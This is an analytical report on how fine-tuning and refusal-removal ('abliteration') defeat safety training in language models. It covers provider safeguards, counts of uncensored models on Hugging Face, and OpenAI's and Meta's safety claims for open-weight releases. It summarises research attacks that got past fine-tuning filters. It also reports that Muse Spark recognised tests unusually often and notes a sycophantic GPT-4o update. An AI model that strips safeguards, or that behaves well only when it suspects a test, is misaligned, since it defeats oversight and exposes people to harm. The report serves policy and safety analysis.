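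They estimated the total cost at under $245. About $63 was for fine-tuning, but that figure is a guess. OpenAI had no public price, so they assumed it would charge 30 times as much as for GPT-3.5. Most of the rest went to preparing the examples. Fine-tuning on roughly 30 examples, a tenth of the set, also brought the rate close to 100%, although more of the answers then included warnings to the user.

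Zhan and colleagues counted an answer as a success even if it discouraged the user from going ahead, so their 94.9% success rate isn't comparable with the 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which counts only replies with the top harm score. The test requests also came from the same two sources as the training examples. On 16 harder requests, the fine-tuned model answered 10 immediately and the other six only after the researchers persisted. The original GPT-4 refused those six throughout. In the main test, one researcher generated the answers and another graded them without knowing which model had written each one.

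The fine-tuned model stayed useful. It scored 0.813 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.820 before fine-tuning and 0.690 for the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its largest loss on any of five tests was three points, on a test of common sense. The mathematics scores are not very informative, because GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 2% of the grade-school problems, far below its accuracy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The test probably didn't let the models work through the problems step by step.

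OpenAI responded to the findings by adding safeguards, including a filter that blocked some harmful prompts. When Zhan and colleagues ran their method again, it was harder to carry out, but their original training examples still passed.

This result and the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo are now historical. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of both models. The experiments are still good evidence that a stronger base model didn't prevent harmful fine-tuning, and that the service's safeguards in 2023 didn't prevent it either. They don't measure how often a harmful job would pass any provider's checks today.

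### Testing the tuned model before release

The provider can also test how a model behaves, regardless of how it was trained. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft's 2025 description of Azure included a similar test between training and deployment.

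Setting a threshold for each category makes sense, because in the 2023 experiments fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. OpenAI's list names none of these as a category, although its category for illicit advice could cover much of the first three. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test requests, so a customer told that a model passed can't tell whether it would have refused 99% of harmful requests or 80%.

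The test has to be fairly lenient for the same reason as the data screen. If OpenAI had trained 200,000 models and a strict test had wrongly blocked 1% of them, customers would have lost the use of 2,000 acceptable models.

A safety test can also miss harmful behavior that appears only under conditions it doesn't cover. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on their standard test but was far more harmful under other conditions. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that evaded standard safety checks, and Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *No, of Course I Can!*, got past the protections of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged a vulnerability. The bounty is evidence that OpenAI accepted the report, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

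OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well. Many would have used its Evals platform for this, but OpenAI is closing it on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to a separate tool called Promptfoo.

### Filters, monitoring and withdrawal

There is much less public evidence about what happens after deployment. The off-the-shelf filters that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023 missed most of the harmful replies. A provider could catch more of them by having a language model grade each reply, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-4, but would have to pay to run a second model on all of the first one's output.

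Who controls the filter also matters. Google Cloud announced in 2026 that Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses, was generally available on its gateway for AI agents. Customers switch it on themselves to enforce their own organisation's rules. This helps a bank control what its chatbot writes to the public, but it does little to stop a customer who fine-tuned the model to get harmful answers. Protection against that customer has to come from filters that the provider runs.

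Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge from outside. Qi and colleagues report that their jobs triggered none of the safety measures on the fine-tuning service, but they stopped and told OpenAI once they had their results. Zhan and colleagues were working with OpenAI, so it had no reason to close their account. To find out whether a provider would notice a customer misusing a tuned model over several weeks, researchers would have to misuse one unannounced, and they have good reasons not to.

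Withdrawing a model is the only measure that clearly works. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, but reserves the right to act sooner for safety or legal compliance. Customers lose access once OpenAI shuts a model down, though it may sometimes let a developer keep using the model by paying for dedicated capacity.

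Providers have difficulty knowing when to withdraw a customer's fine-tuned model. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering after problems came to light in wide use. A customer's private model may have only a few users, and if the customer wanted it to be harmful, none of them will complain.

### Which services remain in late 2026

OpenAI has mostly stopped taking new fine-tuning work, and its remaining customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, covers models in the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest of which is due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second kind, in which the customer writes a program that grades the model's answers and training favours the ones with high grades. It works only with o4-mini, which is due to shut down on the same date, so this kind of fine-tuning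 will end then unless OpenAI adds another model. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing the service, so it is not an admission that the safety problems proved too hard.

Google, by contrast, is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available, including continuous tuning, and Google opened previews for two other Flash models on 22 June 2026. Google trains and serves the tuned models on its own servers, so it can apply every layer of control.

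Google's customer guide explains how to choose the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier, which is much more control than OpenAI allowed in 2023. Google recommends leaving these settings alone for a first job. Customers can also choose to have the finished model evaluated, and the guide's example scores fluency. The instructions for setting up a job don't mention a safety test. Google may well run checks that it doesn't describe there, but a customer following the instructions would have no reason to think that anyone had checked the model's refusals.

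Kazdan and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic both offered fine-tuning, with filters against openly harmful data. The Anthropic model they attacked was Claude Haiku. Anthropic's service may have changed since their tests.

| Provider | Models customers can fine-tune | Published controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, for existing customers | Test in 13 categories, with a block on failure |
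| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for current customers | Data screening and a test before deployment (2025 description) |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite in preview from June 2026 | Optional evaluation, set up by the customer |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku, when Kazdan and colleagues tested it | Filters on training data |

Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes full fine-tuning and LoRA for models such as Llama 3.1. A provider can filter and monitor a tuned model's use, or withdraw the model, only while it stays on the provider's servers, so a service like Crusoe's loses these controls when the customer downloads the weights. A customer rejected by one provider could also fine-tune an open-weight model on rented hardware, which limits how much misuse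 any single company can prevent by tightening its checks.

### Why the base model's refusals don't carry over

A base model's harmfulness rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for a fine-tuned copy. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate between 0% and 5.5% before fine-tuning, depending on the system prompt. Its fine-tuned copies had rates from 4.2% to 91.8%, depending on the training data and the length of training. In Fraser and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell after fine-tuning. If a provider reports that its base model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and a school uses a copy fine-tuned for tutoring, that figure describes a model with different weights from the one the students will use.

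The provider's checks might justify confidence in the fine-tuned copy. A claim about those checks is a safeguard claim, and the evidence for it has to come from running jobs through the whole service. For example, a red team could sign up as ordinary customers, submit a range of harmful and borderline datasets, and count how many working harmful models they get back. Zhan and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues ran partial versions of this test, but they set out to succeed, so their results are closer to a worst case than to an average.

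One can't find the layers' combined miss rate by testing them separately and multiplying. Suppose the data screen misses one harmful job in five and the later test misses one harmful model in five. If the two failed independently, one harmful job in 25 would get through both. But an attacker who has found data that passes the screen will probably work on passing the test as well, and in the worst case every job that passes the first passes the second, so one in five gets through. A second layer did help against the Qi team's ten innocuous-looking examples, but the team hadn't designed them to survive the added refusals.

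A test result for the whole service also goes out of date when any part of the service changes. OpenAI changed its filters after Zhan and colleagues' report, so their success rate no longer described the service. A favourable result would likewise go out of date if the provider loosened a filter threshold to stop blocking honest customers.

Responsibility is also divided between the provider and the customer. The provider can't see the instructions, user interface or audience a customer will later add, and OpenAI tells customers to check that a tuned model suits their purpose. Qi and colleagues argue that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did. That is a lot to ask of a small company, and most probably won't do it. Qi and colleagues also think it unclear who, if anyone, would be liable under current law if someone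 is hurt after fine-tuning removes a safeguard, because the customer's training may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm.

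## Altered models in circulation

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers altered themselves. The best place to look for altered models outside the laboratory is Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, where anyone can upload one. The site hosted over two million models by September 2025. People who upload models without refusals often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning the refusal direction has been erased), so researchers can find many of them with a search.

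### How many there are

The most widely quoted numbers come from two press reports from May 2026. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, quoted the developer of an automated guardrail-removal tool as saying that people had made more than 3,500 models with it.

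Researchers have made larger counts. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 words and word stems such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used machine learning to find models similar to a small set of known examples. The AI security company 10a Labs made the most detailed count, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by combining keyword searches in several languages with a search of 15 prolific publishers' accounts.

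| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models resembling known uncensored ones | 11,000 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that matched the keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories that GPT-5 classed as linked to refusal removal | 12,360 |
| The Irish Times | To May 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its developer's count | over 3,500 |
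| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |

These totals measure different things, so they don't show growth from one row to the next. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which would also catch storytelling models whose refusals nobody had altered. When 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its 17,727 search results, GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches. If the same share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were false matches, about 2,600 would not belong in his count. 10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's decisions by hand, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown. Keyword searches also miss altered models whose names don't suggest the alteration, and none of these counts covers private copies.

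Duplicates inflate the totals much more. People often compress an altered model so that it runs on a home computer, then upload the compressed copy as a new repository. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. The rest were merged models and harmful datasets. If NPR's 6,000 listings include copies at the same rate, they represent roughly 1,800 different models.

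The toolmaker's figure probably includes copies as well. 10a Labs found about 1,500 originals published between the tool's release in November 2025 and early March 2026, and its figures suggest that the tool produced a little over half of them, or about 800. At that pace, the tool would have produced about 1,200 originals by May, well short of the toolmaker's 3,500. Counting copies would easily make up the difference.

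### Downloads

The toolmaker told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with his software 13 million times. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for his whole list, although Hugging Face gave no figure for 837 of the repositories. By comparison, one ordinary model of modest size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

The number of downloads can also differ from the number of users, which Hugging Face doesn't publish. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts. At ten new machines a day, that one user would add 3,650 downloads a year. The count can also be lower than the number of users, because one person can download a model and pass it on, and Hugging Face doesn't record downloads from other sites.

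The top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty had 85.8%. The abstract of Sokhansanj's paper gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of accounts, but that must be a slip, because 5% of his 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 65 would have at least 85.8%.

The models people alter are mostly small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's list was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, and 41% of 10a Labs' entries had between 3 and 8 billion. A count of thousands of altered models is therefore weak evidence of how many people have a highly capable model without refusals.

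### Speed and skill

The toolmaker also said that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Nobody else seems to have confirmed the time, but it is believable, since laboratory experiments had already removed safeguards from older models in minutes. The Financial Times used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

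The newspaper's test is useful because journalists did it, whereas an experiment by specialists can show that removal is cheap but not that other people will manage it. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, the AI security company that worked with the Financial Times, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do this. That is plausible for small models but can't be right for Llama 3.3, whose 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes even in heavily compressed form. The article doesn't say what computer the journalists used. Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, so it benefits if they worry about this.

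10a Labs' figures suggest that the tool increased production. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards, and the number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. But only a little over half of the later models were credited to the tool, and the other 150 or so a month were still well above the old rate. Either production was growing anyway or many people used the tool without mentioning it. Unreported use is quite possible, because 38% of all the originals had no information about which tool their makers used.

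About 61% of publishers uploaded only one altered model. Publishers work with whatever base models are popular. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new altered releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models and found little sign that publishers prefer Chinese models as such.

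### Whether the labels are accurate

An uploader can call a model uncensored without having changed it much. Sokhansanj tested this by comparing 20 altered models with five unaltered ones on 50 requests covering fraud, disinformation, bias and breaches of European and Chinese rules. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the replies, and in 99.7% of 300 cases it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied.

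The labels are broadly right, though the altered models still failed to comply with about ten requests out of fifty on average. The exact figure may not be typical of the whole site, because Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by favouring the largest and newest in each family, and most uploaded models are smaller.

He also concludes that removing refusals doesn't make a model less capable. His evidence is that only about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense, but that figure doesn't show whether the other replies were correct. The Financial Times and Alice tests have the same limit. Altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, which shows that the refusals were gone, but the article doesn't report whether an expert checked the technical answers.

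### What people use them for

Nobody can monitor the downloaded copies, so no good estimate exists of how much harm has followed. Researchers have looked instead at the software people build around these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended a model without refusals. Of these projects, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were document-processing programs.

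10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware but also, more vaguely, any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The dataset held only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 were something else. A published project may also have no users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of seven each. Projects built on one publisher's models had over a third of the stars.

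New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links this increase, which began before the automated removal tool existed, to a popular program that makes models easy to run at home. If that is right, the number of people using altered models depends more on how easy the models are to run than on how many exist.

Earlier research suggests that criminals don't specifically need altered models. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) identified eight models behind malicious services built on language models. Those they classed as uncensored included two open models and two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. The OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and phishing material. Open models have improved a great deal since, so the ranking may well have changed, but criminals will presumably still pick whichever model works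 best.

NPR cites a handful of cases as evidence of misuse and calls them anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get a model to help with scam calls, and another user recommending a removal tool. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not that the models gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, or that an attack followed.

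Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information altered models give than about their tone. Some respond to a violent plan with enthusiasm, and he thinks this could push an isolated person further. A test that checks only whether a model complies would not detect this enthusiasm.

### What the hosting sites allow

After NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described the software as available on "kind of the black market". NPR's story, carried by WYSU (2026), points out that people get the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets.

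Hugging Face's rules, dated April 2025, deal mainly with harmful content. They forbid content designed to break into systems or generate malware, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material, and Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. Thousands of models openly labelled as having their refusals removed are still listed, so the company evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

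GitHub has a similar policy for the tools. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

Stricter rules would probably work better against the people who copy models than against those who alter them. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, while over a thousand accounts made the altered models. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so the effect of its disappearance is hard to judge. The toolmaker told NPR that he is already working to keep his tool available in case the sites take altered models down.

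A company can also sell access to an altered model, so customers don't need their own hardware to run it. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. By September 2026, the trade outlet SC Media reported, a new company was selling access to altered versions of recent models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser or an API. A model's large size is much less of a safeguard when someone else will run it. Unlike a publisher that offers a model for download, this company could still control how customers used its models. It offered an optional moderation layer and was working on preventing violence, but it had not yet set up robust identity checks.

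### The case for unrestricted models

The company says it wants to let defenders move as fast as attackers. A security team may need to reproduce an attack to test its defences, and a model that refuses to write exploits is little help. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms find altered models useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Hunter told NPR that police could use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. These are good reasons for some people to have such models, though a vetted team could also get one under an agreement that kept the model away from everyone else.

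After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). In an emergency, a defender may not have time to ask a provider for an exemption. But Hugging Face didn't say that anyone had altered the model, so its example supports open models with light restrictions more than it supports removing refusals.

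The toolmaker objects to the refusals themselves. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. One can agree that companies refuse too much and still think that some refusals, such as those about biological weapons, are worth keeping, but with his tool only the user makes that choice.

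Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, defended open weights on broader grounds in a letter published on 24 July 2026, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, the signatories argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models, stop a few companies from capturing all the gains, and allow many researchers to find weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

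Many of the signatories make, host or sell products for open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Their point about research is still strong, because nearly everything known about why refusals are fragile comes from models whose weights outsiders could examine.

According to NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), a Turkish report on the letter, the signatories also concede the main difficulty, which is that released weights leave the developer's control and altered versions are hard to track. They argue that a ban would be the wrong response. Their argument is about whether to publish weights at all, and one can agree with it while accepting that the refusals in a published model will not last.

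## How developers have worded their safety claims

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or has to judge whether its release was wise, mostly has to rely on the developer's own documents, which vary in quality. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, describes large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that some developers have given readers little to examine.

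OpenAI and Meta have both published model weights along with claims about how dangerous the models are, but they treat altered versions very differently. To judge one of these claims, it helps to know whether it is about inability, propensity or safeguards, and whether the company tested the released model or a copy it had tried to make dangerous.

### What OpenAI conceded about gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Near the start of the model card, OpenAI writes that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" or train them directly to do harm. It adds that it could not then add further safeguards or revoke access. Readers therefore can't treat the card's refusal figures as a limit on what a determined person could get from the models.

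OpenAI also says it calls the document a model card and not a system card because other people will build gpt-oss into many different systems and make their own decisions about safety, whereas OpenAI's own products put other protections around the model. Readers need to know whether a developer tested the model alone or a whole product, because a product's refusal rate may depend partly on filters that someone running the weights at home doesn't have.

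The card contains claims of all three kinds. The propensity claim is that the models are "designed to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default". To support it, OpenAI sent the unaltered models requests for forbidden content and had language models grade the replies. The metric is the share of replies that weren't unsafe, so a harmless answer counts as a success even if the model didn't refuse. On the standard test, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in each of eight categories. OpenAI concedes that its recent models score close to the maximum on this test, which makes it of little use for measuring further progress. On a harder test with longer, more realistic conversations, the same model scored between 0.692 and 0.967 across 11 categories.

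In its summary of the harder test, OpenAI says that both gpt-oss models tend to do significantly better than o4-mini, one of its closed models. That is fair for gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher in nine categories and the same in one. OpenAI notes that the smaller model did worse than o4-mini on requests involving violent crime, but not that gpt-oss-120b did too (0.817 against o4-mini's 0.845).

OpenAI words its main inability claim in two ways. The first is that "the default model does not reach our indicative thresholds for High capability" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Alone, this tells a reader little about open weights, because "default" excludes changes other people make to the model. The second, from the worst-case test, is that the larger model "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned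 it with its best training methods. The second claim is the relevant one for release because it covers altered versions.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b only for biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where it saw a plausible chance of the model reaching High capability. Its claim about self-improvement rests on the unaltered model. That seems reasonable, because the tests are programming and research tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, so removing refusals would probably change little. OpenAI did not retrain the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so the reader has to assume that nobody could make it more dangerous than the larger model, which is likely.

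OpenAI quotes its own earlier position that a developer should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". That range depends largely on how the developer interprets "reasonable" and "feasibly". OpenAI's simulated attacker was well funded, for example, but did no further pretraining.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss is inconsistent in how confidently it says that the release would not advance what open models can do in biology. In the introduction, OpenAI writes "We found that the answer is no". Later it writes "we believe it is unlikely". In the detailed results, it adds that gpt-oss-120b got the highest score on some of the biosecurity tests and that no single open model was consistently best. The later wording fits the evidence better. OpenAI let its own models browse the web during the long-form biology test but ran the rival open models without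 browsing, which probably overstated gpt-oss's relative strength. That error makes OpenAI's conclusion more likely to be right, but many readers will only see the introduction, which has the most confident wording.

The card also describes filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on refusal. However, the comparison with o4-mini suggested that the filtering had removed little hazardous knowledge from gpt-oss-120b.

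### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as primarily an in-house tool, at least for the moment. It powered Meta's assistant, Meta AI.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, issued on 28 April, rates the model "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Meta's framework requires the lower rating before the company will deploy a model.

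Meta states the first rating with varying confidence. In the abstract, it judges that the model is "likely reaching" the high-risk category. In the risk summary, it says an unprotected deployment "meets" the threshold. In the explanation, it is "unable to rule out" that public use could materially contribute to the threats it considers. Failing to rule out a risk is a much weaker claim than finding one. Treating the two alike is cautious, but the three wordings give readers different answers about how dangerous Muse Spark would be without safeguards.

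The two ratings differ because of three measures: making the system refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who persistently try to misuse it, and monitoring long-term for possible attackers. Meta reports that the deployed system refused 98.0% of requests in one biological test and 99.4% in a test on chemical agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest rival in both tests, refused 95.4% and 97.6%.

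Meta uses these figures to justify release. The abstract cites "state-of-the-art refusal across a range of benchmarks" in chemistry and biology, and the next sentence begins "We therefore release Muse Spark". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a later variant, also follows the same evidence with "therefore". Sentences like these base a safeguard claim on a propensity measurement. The refusal tests measure how the system responds to direct requests, but a safeguard has to work against someone who keeps trying.

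Meta also tested that, and the results were worse. When an automated attacker adapted its prompts over several turns, Muse Spark broke Meta's content policy in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These attacks covered forbidden content in general, so the figure isn't a failure rate for weapons requests. But it shows how much a model's behaviour under adaptive attack can differ from its behaviour in a plain refusal test, even when its weights are unchanged.

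Another problem for propensity claims in particular is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test, which makes the test poor evidence of its usual behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta's follow-up gives some reassurance, as it found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

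Meta's wording is otherwise sound for a closed model. It limits the conclusion to "deployment within Meta AI", where Meta can see how people use the system, block accounts and fix faults. The scorecard also shows that Meta knows refusal can hide ability. It leaves Claude Opus 4.6 out of the main table of chemical and biological capabilities because that model refused so often.

The ratings depended more on safeguards as the model improved. In its July 2026 *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta couldn't rule out high risk for the unprotected model in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. It again rated the protected version moderate or lower. With version 1.1, Meta also began selling API access to outside developers, but it still didn't release the weights.

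### What remains of the rating once the weights are public

In its launch post for Muse Spark, Meta credited the model's "strong refusal behavior" to filtering the pretraining data, later safety training, and guardrails around the system. Some of these safeguards would be easier to undo than others if Meta published the weights.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | Can the person who downloads them undo it? |
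|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Yes | Only by supplying the missing knowledge, through training or documents |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes, usually with a little fine-tuning |
| Filters and guardrails around the model | Only if Meta publishes them too | Yes, by not running them |
| Monitoring and blocking of users | No | Nothing to undo |

Filtering is the most durable of these, but it can't have removed much of what Muse Spark knew. The model Meta tested scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, far above even the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study, though that model was much smaller.

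Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. If Muse Spark answers 2% of dangerous biology requests, it scores about 0.018 (0.884 × 0.02). If fine-tuning raised that share to 95%, the highest they saw in Llama models, it would score 0.84, nearly fifty times as high, though the model would have gained no knowledge. This calculation is not an estimate of danger, because it mixes tests that Meta ran separately and treats multiple-choice accuracy as a measure of usable help. But it shows that nearly all of the gap between the ratings could come from factors that someone with the weights controls.

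For a model with public weights, the rating before safeguards is more informative than the rating after them. A developer could still justify a lower rating by showing that the safeguards in the weights survive determined retraining, though no published defence has managed this without a large loss of ability. It could also publish a version with less of the dangerous knowledge, or argue that people already have open models that are just as dangerous, so releasing another adds little risk.

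Meta's own tables offer some support for the last argument. The scores below are percentages from six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The Muse Spark scores come from the April report. The others come from Meta's evaluation of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which NVIDIA (2026) reproduces on its page for that model.

| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
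| MBCT | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| VCT (virology) | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, did better than Muse Spark on three of the tests and worse on the other three, and their averages are almost identical. Meta may not have tested the two models under the same conditions, and the tests don't cover everything that led it to rate Muse Spark as high risk. Still, the results suggest that by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model with about as much relevant knowledge as the first Muse Spark.

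That argument is about marginal risk and doesn't lower the absolute rating. If Muse Spark is high risk without safeguards, a model with similar scores whose safeguards anyone can remove is presumably high risk too, and Meta would be adding a second high-risk model to the first.

### The weights appear

Meta released the weights on 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. Meta's April and July reports rated earlier versions, so those ratings don't automatically apply to this one.

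Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in a few sentences. Meta acknowledges that open weights carry "considerations" of their own and writes that the model has "additional safety post-training for that reason". It adds that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

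The first of these statements describes extra safety training, and the evidence on fine-tuning gives little reason to expect much from it. More safety training can make a model refuse more often as released, but it hasn't reliably made refusals harder to remove. The announcement doesn't mention any special training meant to resist tampering.

The announcement claims "strong safeguards" but doesn't specify against whom. The safeguards could well be strong against someone who types a dangerous request into an unaltered copy of the model. Supporting the claim for someone who retrains the model would require a result from a retrained copy, and the announcement gives none. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will follow soon.

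"Met the thresholds" is harder still to classify because Meta doesn't say in the announcement what the thresholds are, or whether it rated the model before or after safeguards. If the thresholds are for the model with its safeguards on, the claim has the same weakness as the April rating, without the monitoring that supported that rating. If Meta retrained a copy, as OpenAI did, and found that it stayed below high risk, the claim would be a strong inability claim, and Meta would have good reason to say so. Meta has also renamed its framework since April, from the Advanced AI Scaling Framework to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so "thresholds" may not mean what it did in the earlier reports.

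The same post encourages people to fine-tune the model and names a tool for doing it. This is normal for an open release and useful to honest developers, but it means that Meta expects altered versions to exist, and the safety paragraph would be more useful if it covered them. According to Meta, two Apple desktop computers can run the model. Retraining it would take much more hardware.

Few outside obligations would force Meta to word its safety claims more clearly. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, but Meta refused to sign it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The underlying law still applies to any model that regulators consider a systemic risk, whatever its licence.

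### Ratings borrowed by Muse Glimmer

Two months before Muse Spark Open, Meta had published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights that it distilled from Muse Spark by training on that model's outputs. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for compressed copies that run on home computers, Meta says Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under its framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. It still assessed the model "as a matter of prudence" and rated its chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower".

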